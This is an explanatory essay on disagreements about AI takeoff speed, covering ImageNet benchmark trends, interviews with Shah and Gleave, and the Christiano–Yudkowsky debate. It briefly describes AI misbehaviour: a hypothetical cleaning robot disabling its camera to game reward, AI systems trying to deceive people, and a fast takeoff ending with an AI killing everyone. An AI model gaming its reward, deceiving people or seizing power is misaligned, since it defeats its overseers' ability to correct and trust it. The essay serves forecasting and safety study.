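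His example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values passing between the layers of a network during training to keep them in a steady range. Greenblatt considers it a large advance because removing it from current networks would greatly harm their performance, even after retuning. Yet by his figures, the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. He thinks the gain was small probably because the researchers stopped improving their system once they had the record.

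Suppose a new method could cut the error on a benchmark from 10% to 7% with a year of careful tuning. Its inventors reach 9.8% after a month and publish, because that is enough for a paper. Another group adopts the method and reaches 9.1%, then a third reaches 8.3%, and so on. A graph of the results shows a series of modest gains by different groups, although most of the gains came from a single idea.

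Greenblatt does not show that the batch normalization team could have gone much further at the time. But Koch and Peterson separately reached a similar view of the incentives. They argue that when a paper's importance depends on setting a record score, the safest career choice is to do so with the least effort, usually by making a small change to the current best system.

The incentive was probably weaker in the contest itself. Entrants didn't learn their rivals' scores until the end, so they couldn't stop just past the winning mark and had reason to do as well as they could. Greenblatt names ResNet as a likely exception to his argument, a case where beating the record by a wide margin was easy. ResNet and AlexNet both won the contest, which fits this reading, but two cases are too few to establish it.

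Competition between many groups also smooths the curve, by making it depend less on any one team. Without the winning team, the best error in 2012 would have been 26.2% instead of 16.4%. In 2014 it would have been 7.3% instead of 6.7%, because a team from Oxford was close behind. By then dozens of teams were working with similar networks.

A graph of the state of the art also looks smooth because it includes only records, so it can never show performance getting worse. The 2014 entries had error rates from 6.7% to 99.5%, and the curve includes only the best of them. Researchers know from their own work that most attempts fail, but the graph they show others leaves out the failures.

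An average score hides differences between categories. For each of the 1,000 categories, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry achieved from 2012 to 2014. These accuracies averaged 94.6%, but ranged from 100% on 121 categories to only 59% on the hardest. The hard categories included hooks, water bottles and restaurants. If programs had suddenly gone from 20% to 80% on one category, the average would have risen by only 0.06 points, so a breakthrough for someone who cared about that category would not have stood out on the leaderboard.

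Finally, researchers replace a benchmark when scores get close to the maximum. Once the error is down to 3%, even a perfect program can gain only three points, so large steps are impossible. Campolo says researchers usually respond by designing a harder test with more room for gradual gains. They then follow the new curve as it rises, and few of them spend long looking at the flat end of the old one. The organisers retired the ImageNet classification contest after 2017. One commenter on Greenblatt's post said that by then the interesting progress was in systems that could label the photographs without having trained on the contest's own examples, which the old leaderboard did not measure.

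### How often large gains happen

The ImageNet contest is a single series with eight points. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021, in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. The longest series had only 13 improvements, so they first developed their method on 1,731 world records in 25 categories of speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game in the shortest time.

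In both cases, the typical improvement gets smaller as the records add up. For machine learning they used this model:

log(L(Rₜ) − L(Rₜ₊₁)) = α + β log(t) + noise, where L(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

Rₜ is the error rate at the t-th record. L converts an error rate into log-odds, which stretches the scale near zero. A drop from 50% to 49% is 0.04 units on this scale, while a drop from 2% to 1% is 0.70. α sets the size of a benchmark's first improvement, and β sets how quickly later improvements shrink. In the model, each benchmark has its own α, drawn from a distribution shared by all benchmarks, so the estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records also uses data from the others.

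Erdil and Sevilla estimated β at about −0.57, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first. To test the model, they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the rest. The mean absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change in the record.

The model's noise term has a standard deviation of about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so an improvement can easily be 2.7 times larger or smaller than the model predicts. About 2% of the predictions were wrong by a factor of about 7.4. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times larger than the recent ones should happen at most about once in 50 improvements. They say sudden large gains are unlikely but can't be ruled out.

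If large gains came at random, at a rate of one in 50 improvements, a student who followed one benchmark through 13 improvements would have about a 77% chance of never seeing a large gain. Across all 1,552 improvements, there would be about 30. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether jumps happen if one had followed a single leaderboard closely and the other had looked across hundreds.

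AlexNet's improvement was 0.57 units on the log-odds scale, almost five times the previous year's 0.12. Under the model, a jump that large is very surprising but not impossible. The lasting change of pace is harder to explain with the model. Erdil and Sevilla saw a few speedruns in which slow progress suddenly became fast, but they left these "trend breaks" for later work because there were too few to model. Their data also consist of published records, which already reflect any smoothing caused by the incentives Greenblatt describes, so large advances in method could be more common than large advances in the record.

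The speedrunning results weaken one version of the training explanation. Gamers show the same pattern of shrinking gains without any research training, so it may be what usually happens when many people try to beat a record. But competition alone doesn't explain the timing. If each attempt were a random draw and the number of attempts per year stayed constant, a record in the top 10% of possible results would take about ten attempts to beat, the next would take about 20, and the gaps between records would keep growing exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps stay constant or grow slowly. A rapid increase in attempts could explain this, and ImageNet did attract more teams in 2013 and again in 2014. But Erdil and Sevilla doubted that explanation because one can fit almost any series by adjusting the number of attempts.

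### Whether the smoothness would last

Greenblatt cautiously concluded that smooth benchmarks are a poor guide to a future in which investment is much higher and researchers' incentives are very different. For example, a company that could earn far more from a large lead than from a small one would have a reason to keep tuning after it passed the record.

One commenter replied to Greenblatt that the incentives may not change much. The commenter expected that before AGI arrives, a great many people will be working hard on tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology, whatever measure they are targeting. If so, the smoothness is real, and the competition that produced it on ImageNet would keep producing it up to advanced AI. This seems right about the effect of having many groups, which changes what the best available system can do from one year to the next. It doesn't apply to averaging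 or to plotting only records, because these change the graph but not the systems.

The same commenter said the reply holds only if AI is a mature technology. Advances tend to be abrupt early in a technology's development and modest later. The first aeroplanes to fly more than a few kilometres were a sharp break from earlier ones, whereas airliners now improve a little each year. If researchers can reach AGI by scaling up existing systems, it would come late in the development of a technology we already have. If it takes a few key innovations, it would come early in the development of a new one. In that case, ImageNet's record after 2012 would be the wrong guide, and AlexNet itself might be a better one.

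Another commenter accepted that incentives add more points to the curve, but did not think this made a jump just before AGI any less likely. A third possibility raised in the discussion was that researchers may search the space of ideas inefficiently, so a simple and powerful discovery could go unnoticed for a long time even with many people looking. Most fields with heavy investment do seem to search fairly well, and the only counterexample offered was relativity in physics. AlexNet gives modest support to the idea that researchers search inefficiently. Researchers had shown by 2009 that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and ImageNet appeared that same year, but no team combined the two and won the contest until 2012.

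## The 2019 interviews with machine-learning doctoral students

Until about 2016, a student who worried about AI risk had few ways to work on it within machine learning. MIRI's research was mostly mathematics about idealised agents. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might break a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, or switch off its camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess. It can't ask a person to check everything it does. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning to clean, or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. A student could test a solution to any of these problems on a small simulated task and submit the results to a machine-learning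 conference, without taking a position on takeoff.

Also in 2016, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. OpenAI and DeepMind built up safety teams at about the same time. In 2017, researchers from both trained a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. About 900 answers were enough. This kind of research used the same software, conferences and graphs as the rest of machine learning.

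Some of the people who opened the field to machine-learning students had not trained in machine learning. Among the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, Amodei had a doctorate in biophysics, Christiano was working towards one in theoretical computer science, and Olah had no degree.

The number of AI safety researchers depends on who counts as one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student at CHAI, said he thought people who had never heard of AI safety did the vast majority of the relevant research. For example, someone who can't get a robot to do what they want may invent a better way for robots to learn from demonstrations. Even researchers whose work bears on human extinction often describe it in terms of smaller problems. A headcount also doesn't show what researchers studied or what they expect from takeoff, but AI Impacts asked a few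 of them.

### Shah's 90%

AI Impacts interviewed five people in 2019 to explore arguments that advanced AI would be safe by default, as it explains in *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*. Two of them, Gleave and Rohin Shah, were doctoral students at CHAI.

Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) did nothing more to prevent it. He called the number extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views.

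Shah's most important reason was gradual takeoff. If capability rises gradually, AI systems should fail in small ways before they can fail in catastrophic ones. Some systems would try to deceive people and get caught before any system could deceive everyone, and researchers would then look for the cause and fix it. Shah cited fairness as a precedent. After someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly, a large amount of research followed.

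Shah put the chance of doom much higher, at about 70%, perhaps more, if an AI system jumped from below human level to ten thousand times human level within a week, though he trusted this number even less. Since his overall estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, the chance of such a jump could be at most 10/70, or about 14%. Shah didn't make this calculation, and neither number was precise enough to rely on.

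In a long conversation recorded by AI Impacts about what follows from gradual takeoff, Shah said very little about why takeoff should be gradual. He also said he had no clear picture of MIRI's reasons for expecting the opposite. He did apply intuitions from machine learning to a different question, and they made him doubt that evolution had built much knowledge into the human brain (Bergal 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*).

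This is roughly what the training explanation predicts, but an assumption picked up from colleagues would look the same in an interview.

One of Shah's own examples contains a jump. He described a computer searching through possible programs for one that plays noughts and crosses well. At first it finds programs made of simple rules, such as taking the centre square or blocking two in a row. Eventually it finds minimax, a method that plays out every possible continuation and never loses. Shah thought AGI built with roughly current techniques would probably contain something like this, a general problem-solving procedure discovered during training. He didn't discuss whether finding one would make capability jump. Weaker versions might come first, such as programs that look only two or three moves ahead.

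### Shah's reasons, a few months later

Shah gave an argument for expecting gradual progress in an online discussion of the interviews some months later. Another participant imagined a company spending $1 billion on one automated search through neural network designs and finding AGI, although no earlier search had come close.

Shah asked why researchers would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without trying $10 million first. The other participant allowed that there might even be a $100 million search just before the largest one. Shah replied that the last tenfold increase should then make little difference. Suppose that a search tries n designs, and that their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected quality of the best one is then

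n / (n + 1)

This is 0.990 with 100 designs and 0.999 with 1,000, so searching ten times as many designs hardly improves the result. Shah admitted that good designs are rarer than this in practice, but thought better search methods made up for it.

The other participant replied that designs for AGI might be extremely rare, perhaps one in ten billion. In that case, ten times as much searching would give about ten times the chance of finding one. Shah answered that designs for something slightly worse than AGI should be more common. If they were ten times as common, a random search would find one before finding AGI about 91% of the time. He expected the real difference to be several orders of magnitude, which would make finding the weaker system first almost certain.

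This argument doesn't depend on experience of machine learning, but it assumes that designs slightly worse than AGI exist and are easier to find. Shah called the alternative fragility, meaning that a small change to a working design would stop it working at all. He pointed out that a search which improves designs step by step can't find a fragile one except by luck. The other participant thought a search might sometimes find one by luck, or might explore a slightly new set of designs.

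Shah did appeal to his field when discussing the size of the systems. He accepted that making a model larger might hugely increase its intelligence, but said this didn't seem to match machine-learning practice so far. His opponent objected that anyone extending the trends from before 2011 would have missed the deep learning revolution. Shah answered that the change in 2012 was in the amount of computing power people used. He suspected that plotting performance against computing power would have predicted the results fairly well, while plotting it against calendar years would have done badly. This defence works only if people know in advance to plot computing power, which was far from obvious before AlexNet.

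He also expected one quantity to jump, the number of tasks AI can do. Shah thought that people can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to learn from culture, and that nearly all tasks need these abilities at close to human level. Suppose 1,000 tasks each require a score between 95 and 100 on some underlying ability, and AI gains one point a month. For years, AI can do none of the tasks. It then masters all 1,000 in about five months, although the ability has risen at a constant rate. Shah disliked the number of tasks as a measure for this reason. Someone who cared mainly about jobs might reasonably prefer it, and would see a jump.

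### Tricks, computing power and near-equal predecessors

In his interview, Gleave associated the case for a jump in AI progress with a sudden insight, but he didn't think AI advanced that way. In his experience, progress came from "lots of bags of tricks and a lot of compute". He didn't expect a sudden increase in computing power either, because well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it and designing their own chips. His one exception was that progress might be sudden if funding collapsed for some years while chips kept improving, and the money then returned.

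Gleave thought the strongest case for a jump came from what researchers see while training a system. A program learning a video game may score close to zero for days because it hasn't found the first reward, and then improve rapidly once it has. He didn't think such jumps would be large enough to matter, because researchers would already have trained other systems that were almost as capable.

Suppose a new program's score rises from 0 to 90 points in one afternoon of training, but another group's program, finished last month, already scores 85. The researcher sees a gain of 90 points, while the best available score has risen by five. People could already use the older program for most of what the new one can do.

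The answer holds only if the earlier program made the same leap. If only systems above a certain size make that leap, the first one large enough will have no predecessor nearly as good. ImageNet has examples of both situations, since the runner-up was close behind the winner in 2014 but far behind AlexNet in 2012.

Gleave also considered whether progress could jump if companies built many narrow systems that together could do almost everything, since the complete set might be far more useful than half of it. He found this somewhat more plausible than the other scenarios, but still unlikely, because people could do the tasks that AI couldn't. If AI can do eight of the ten parts of a job, a company can hire people for the other two and get much of the benefit early.

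Gleave could still imagine very fast exponential growth without a jump. He thought it plausible that the world economy would double in six months before it had ever doubled in 24, although he leaned slightly towards a slower takeoff. He was trying to recall the definition in Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", and suspected that he had misremembered it. "Takeoff speeds" uses intervals of one year and four years.

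It is less clear how confident Gleave was that there would be no sudden jump. In the summary above the transcript, AI Impacts wrote that he considered discontinuous progress "extremely unlikely". A commenter couldn't find anything that strong in the transcript, where Gleave said he didn't see much reason to expect discontinuous progress and didn't expect a sudden jump. He could have said both things whether he put the probability of a jump at 2% or at 20%. Anyone who cites the interview as evidence that machine-learning training produces very confident expectations is probably relying on AI Impacts' wording.

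Gleave also gave a 10–20% chance that AGI would need only more computing power and small changes to current techniques, and about a 50% chance that it would be radically different from those techniques. This weakens his argument from accumulated tricks, because the recent history of deep learning is a less reliable guide to how AGI will arrive if AGI may well come from another approach. He could reply that AI researchers have changed approaches several times and that each approach still advanced by accumulation, but he did not say so in the interview.

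He also thought in 2019 that deep learning was slowing down compared with 2012 and 2013. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had already surprised him. He hadn't expected its standard training method to work on such a complicated game, but it did because OpenAI gave it enough computing power. He took this as a sign that progress might need fewer deep insights than he had thought. The much larger models built since then suggest that he misread the trend when he saw a slowdown. So even researchers who follow the same results and expect no sudden jump can disagree about how fast progress will be.

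### Which reasons come from research

Only some of these reasons draw on research experience. Gleave's remark about tricks and computing power does, as does Shah's remark that larger models hadn't become hugely more intelligent in practice. Gleave's point about near-equal predecessors partly does too, since it helps to know how often laboratories train similar systems, but anyone who has studied a competitive industry could make the same argument about cars or aeroplanes.

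Someone could make the other arguments without knowing anything about machine learning. An investor could see that companies were already spending heavily on chips. Shah's belief that developers would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, is a claim about incentives. The argument that companies could hire people to do what machines can't is basic economics.

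Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, made a similar observation in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020). She found it interesting that largely technical researchers had based so much of their reasoning on claims that weren't particularly technical. She suggested that economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of these claims, including the claim that AI progresses through many small advances, which she thought neuroscientists might also judge better. That claim sounds the most like something researchers would learn from experience, but seeing many small advances in machine learning doesn't necessarily show a student whether intelligence as a whole consists of small parts.

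Training may have affected Gleave in a different way, by shaping which arguments he would accept. He attributed about 40% of his optimism to finding the case for AI risk unconvincing. He said he was less moved than many people by informal arguments that appealed only to mathematical intuition, and he wanted proofs or experiments. He realised that this might be unfair, since some of the dangers could appear only in very advanced systems, and the evidence he wanted might then come too late. A person with these standards would discount the argument for an intelligence explosion even if they had never looked at a benchmark curve. His standards resemble the reliance on empirical evidence that Steinhardt describes as the field's default.

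### The same conclusion from other training

Bergal wrote that all five people AI Impacts had interviewed seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity. Besides Shah and Gleave, they were Christiano, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University known for work on common-sense reasoning. Her notes include evidence for four of them but nothing from Davis, so his view is the least certain.

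Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems rather than rank systems on leaderboards. Hanson had reached his view by 2008, mainly from economics, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that many people still overestimated the chance of a very fast, very concentrated takeoff. Machine-learning training therefore can't be necessary for expecting smooth progress.

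The interviews can't show whether machine-learning training makes people more likely to expect smooth progress, because AI Impacts chose people who were relatively optimistic about safety. For Shah at least, that optimism depended heavily on progress being smooth. Suppose that training has no effect, and that 100 of 200 researchers expect a jump while the other 100 expect smooth progress. If ten of the first group and 50 of the second are optimistic, five in six optimists expect smooth progress. Someone who interviewed only optimists might attribute that to whatever subject the optimists had studied.

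This problem affects how often a view appears in the sample, but Christiano and Hanson are still examples of people who expect smooth progress without having trained in machine learning, however AI Impacts found them. The reasons Shah and Gleave gave also still show how two machine-learning students thought. The project lacked a machine-learning student who expected a jump.

The five were also not independent. Shah, a student at CHAI who was also prominent in the effective altruism movement, wrote in the later discussion that his opinions were probably closest to Christiano's. He pointed to "Takeoff speeds" as a description of continuous takeoff, and Gleave had tried to quote its definition from memory. Both students may therefore have taken some of their language, and perhaps some of their expectations, from Christiano, a theorist. Curves could still have made his view seem natural to them,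 but neither interviewer asked what they had believed before they read him.

### Realism about rationality

Shah gave AI Impacts another explanation for his disagreement with MIRI, which concerns what intelligence is and has little to do with curves. In September 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence resembles momentum more than biological fitness. Momentum has a short, exact formula, mass times velocity. Fitness is also a useful idea, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

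Shah described the realist view as a belief in one true learning algorithm that somebody could find, code and turn into an extremely capable AI. He placed himself much closer to Hanson, who thought intelligence was a large collection of methods for different tasks. Shah had read arguments for the realist view without being persuaded, and he predicted that conversation wouldn't help much.

If this is the real disagreement, the two sides could look at the same ImageNet results and make different predictions about future progress. Someone who thinks intelligence is a collection of methods would see researchers adding to the collection and expect them to continue. A realist would see useful tricks from people who hadn't yet found the main principle, and could accept all the results without expecting the trend to continue.

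Training doesn't seem to determine which view a researcher holds. When the interviewers asked Shah whether he had discussed the question with anyone, he said that a colleague at CHAI named Daniel probably held the realist view. Daniel Filan, a doctoral student there, wrote elsewhere that he expected a theory of rationality about as neat as electromagnetism. He and Shah disagreed about what kind of thing intelligence is, even though they worked at the same centre. Filan may not have expected a jump, however, since a neat theory can still take decades of gradual work to find and apply.

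It is also unclear how much realism explains the dispute with MIRI. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, said that his position was closer to the fitness comparison, and that the case for MIRI's research didn't depend much on the choice. He argued that biologists can't write an equation for an animal's fitness either, but they still gained a great deal from the theory of evolution.

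Shah then asked a more exact question, whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore how the chip does the addition, because the answer is almost always right. Other people can build on the programmer's work in the same way, and many such layers can add up to a search engine. A vague theory can't support such layers, because its errors spread upwards. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough to help much with real AI systems, which he thought were at least one layer further up.

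This question is about the value of MIRI's research and is only loosely connected to takeoff. Yudkowsky himself didn't think an intelligence explosion had to wait for the discovery of a compact core. A person could also reject realism and still expect a jump once a collection of tricks passed some threshold. Realism helps explain who expects a jump from a sudden discovery, but little else about who expects a jump.

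Training in machine learning might itself make people sceptical of realism. In his interview, Shah said that current systems had learned many rules of thumb in training, with no clean division between their goals and their intelligence. Ngo cited the messiness of neural networks and of human and animal minds among his reasons for doubting that intelligence had a simple theory. People who work with such networks every day could easily conclude that intelligence is messy, and then that it will grow piece by piece. In that case, their training would have shaped their expectations of takeoff more through the systems they built than through the shape of the benchmark curves.

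Ngo's later change of mind is a difficulty for that account. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended MIRI-style theoretical research and wrote that he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. One reader objected that without experiments nobody could tell whether the mathematics described anything real. Ngo wrote in the same discussion that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years, and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had once called rationality realism. By then he had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, where he had seen more of large neural networks than most people who still considered intelligence messy.

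## The 2021 argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The definition of takeoff that Gleave tried to recall in his interview comes from Christiano's (2018) blog essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be slow, which he defined to mean that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

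Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, nearly seven times the current rate. Astral Codex Ten gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

His definition doesn't quite measure smoothness. The online discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI's output triples every year. When people and AI each produce 100 units, the total is 200. A year later AI produces 300, so the total has doubled to about 400. Four years before the two were equal, AI produced only about 1 unit and people somewhat less than 100, so output more than doubled over those four years too. This takeoff counts as slow, although AI went from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years.

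Suppose instead that AI output grows tenfold every year, just as regularly. Once AI produces 12.5 units, total output doubles within a year, from 112.5 to 225. It had risen by perhaps a quarter in the preceding four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though output never jumped. A person could therefore expect continuous progress and still bet against him.

### A slightly worse machine

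Christiano's main argument has two premises: a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. If both are true, somebody will build the worse version earlier, and it will already have changed the world when the better one arrives.

Investors would help bring this about. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising $5 billion to train one that could merely transform the world, because the owners would have had six months of enormous profits.

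Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He argued that before any AI is very good at AI research, there will be one that is mediocre at it. At some point AI tools might double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He thought that if some system could go from ordinary ability to an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have started with that earlier system.

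Christiano considered the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view, but thought it a weak analogy for AI. Evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could improve that ability a lot. AI companies, however, do try to make their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and sells millions overnight. A firm that cared about profit would have set one up much earlier.

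### Christiano's own training

Christiano's education was closer to that of the people he disagreed with, although a reader could easily take *Takeoff speeds* for the view of a machine-learning researcher. By 2018 he worked at OpenAI, where he had led the research that taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. But he had studied mathematics at MIT before his doctorate in theoretical computer science, and he wrote for the rationalist community's forums. In 2013 he and Yudkowsky wrote a draft paper on mathematical logic with two other people.

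Christiano was still a graduate student in 2014, when Tomasik charted forecasters' views, and he already doubted that AI would advance in a sudden jump. His later work with neural networks may have made him more confident, but it can't be where the view came from.

His stated reasons don't depend much on machine learning either. They concern how inventors and investors behave and how earlier technologies developed. He did argue that past applications of AI had depended rather little on key insights, but this claim about the field's history was a small part of the essay.

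Christiano is probably the hardest case for the training explanation. He was the leading defender of continuity after Hanson, yet he had the mathematical education and the friends that supposedly lead people to expect a jump. Machine-learning training could still explain why so many students found his argument appealing, but that is a weaker claim than the original.

### Smoothness as a default

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in a chat room, and then argued with Christiano directly. They continued into November, and MIRI published the transcripts.

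Yudkowsky objected mainly to the essay's structure. Christiano took up the arguments for a jump one at a time, gave a reason why each might fail, and returned each time to expecting smooth progress. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had never argued for that expectation. He asked what readers would make of an opposite essay that assumed a sudden takeoff and showed, just as carefully, that each argument for a slow one might be wrong.

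Yudkowsky also thought Christiano's starting point came from picturing a mature manufacturing industry, where many competitors make small innovations that add up to "10% better benchmark performance every year". He thought AGI would be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the first nuclear reactor, where a fairly narrow piece of technology does a great deal once it works at all.

This description of an industry would also fit ImageNet after 2012. Yudkowsky had identified in a theorist the same habit of thought that the training explanation attributes to machine-learning researchers, though he was not making a claim about anyone's education.

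The complaint was only partly fair. In the chat, Christiano named his comparisons: computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. He said Yudkowsky was predicting that AI would be like nuclear weapons, which Christiano regarded as the outer limit of what was plausible. Astral Codex Ten also defends having a default, arguing that someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs more evidence to believe in a huge cliff just out of sight than to believe in more plateau. This is reasonable if the land ahead is of the same kind, but Yudkowsky expected a cliff because he thought AI would take over the research, which had never happened before.

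Yudkowsky also attacked the premises. He accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency contained 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Precursors might also come too late to matter. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself may well come before one that is excellent at it, but perhaps only by a month or an hour.

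Yudkowsky also did not expect AI progress to show up in economic data. Governments take years to approve new medicines and self-driving cars, so he thought AI could become very capable without adding much to output. He expected world economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. If he was right about regulation, Christiano's four-year doubling might never happen, even if the technology improved smoothly.

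### AlphaGo

Yudkowsky's favourite example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. He argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go.

Christiano first questioned how large the break was. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra moves a weaker player gets at the start. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best were as good as a strong amateur. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better, which is close to the old rate. Its successors gained roughly another eight stones. After allowing for the extra computing power, Christiano thought DeepMind had ended up five or six years ahead of the trend.

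Yudkowsky distrusted the unit, suspecting that somebody had chosen it in hindsight, and suggested using Elo, the rating system from chess. Christiano replied that his graph of Go in stones dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation:

3,200 points gained since 2012 ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

The programs had made these 16 years of progress in about five years, which put them 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted some years because DeepMind used more hardware and because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. That left seven to nine years. He later settled on about ten as his best guess and conceded that ten was "just a lot bigger than 5".

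AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress. By Christiano's own figures, AlphaGo and its successors are therefore a borderline case, and Yudkowsky was right that they were more than an ordinary step.

Christiano also argued that a large laboratory can make years of progress at once when it enters a field with little investment, because nobody has yet done the expensive work. Before DeepMind, very few people had worked seriously on Go, and one of the best programs, Zen, was mostly the work of a single programmer. Christiano expected such jumps to become rarer as investment grew. He guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected that to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in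 a single year.

This explanation predicts where jumps will happen, but it supports the forecast of smooth progress to AGI only if AGI comes from the crowded part of the field. Yudkowsky expected a strange and powerful prototype, perhaps from a line of research that few people had funded. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening.

### EfficientZero

In early November Yudkowsky cited a new result that he thought might refute Christiano. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games from two hours of play. Its mean score over 26 games was 1.90 and its median was 1.16, on a scale where a human player scores 1. It beat the human score on 14 of the games. An older DeepMind program, DQN, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96, but needed 500 times as much data.

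At first, Rohin Shah didn't think this looked like a huge leap. He had read "170% better" as 1.7 times the previous record. When he realised it meant 2.7 times, he called it a bigger deal but still not crazy. Yudkowsky considered the ratio of scores meaningless. He wanted to know how much more play the previous best program would have needed to do equally well. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero, the DeepMind program that EfficientZero built on, would have needed about four times as much.

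Christiano was willing to accept a factor of four, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best method of the year before, which had been a fourfold improvement on its predecessor. On those figures, efficiency had risen by factors of four, two and four in successive steps, so someone who extended the trend would have expected a large gain.

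He also explained why the gain had been available. The previous record belonged to SPR, a program from a small academic group. SPR was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next in a game, but worse at searching through possible moves. EfficientZero combined the two strengths, and Christiano thought that joining the older methods alone would have beaten the record by a good margin. The academics had probably not done so because MuZero's search was hard to reproduce.

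Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, found the main improvement so obvious that she was confused DeepMind hadn't already tried it. People had discussed it around 2018. Richard Ngo added that DeepMind regarded both Atari games and learning from little data as steps towards AGI. If a leading laboratory can neglect an obvious improvement in something it cares about, heavy investment may not smooth progress as reliably as Christiano supposed.

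Christiano doubted that DeepMind had tried hard to learn Atari games in two hours, since doing so has almost no commercial value. If it had tried hard and failed, he would have given a similar project only a 10–20% chance of making big progress, and would have counted EfficientZero's result against his view. A large commercial application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would have seriously challenged his view. For example, he would have been truly surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be the missing ingredient for robots.

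Yudkowsky thought Christiano could explain away too much by saying that small fields can advance suddenly because few people work on them. If they can, then AGI could also arrive through a sudden advance in a small field. Go and Atari don't settle whether it could, because both men agreed that neglected areas can advance suddenly.

Knowledge of machine learning affected how people read this result. The gain looked ordinary to Christiano because he could say who held the record and why nobody had combined the methods. Someone could know these details without expecting smooth curves in general. Such details are also easiest to find after the event, and Christiano admitted that he might have trouble getting Yudkowsky to trust his judgement in hindsight.

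### Jumps in ships, bridges and explosives

Another way to settle the argument might be to ask how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) grew over five years to cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the length of bridges, the price of books and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, researchers from MIRI and Berkeley founded AI Impacts, so the study came from much the same circle as the argument. AI Impacts offered the public between $50 and $500 for each strong historical example of a jump.

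For each candidate, the researchers looked for a quantity with historical data and measured jumps in years of earlier progress, as they did with AlexNet. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and bigger jumps large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 of these jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten, which include the first telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. The power of explosives relative to TNT rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then to about 4,500 in 1945.

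The choice of trend line can greatly change how far ahead of its time a technology appears. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that British warships seemed to follow, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s.

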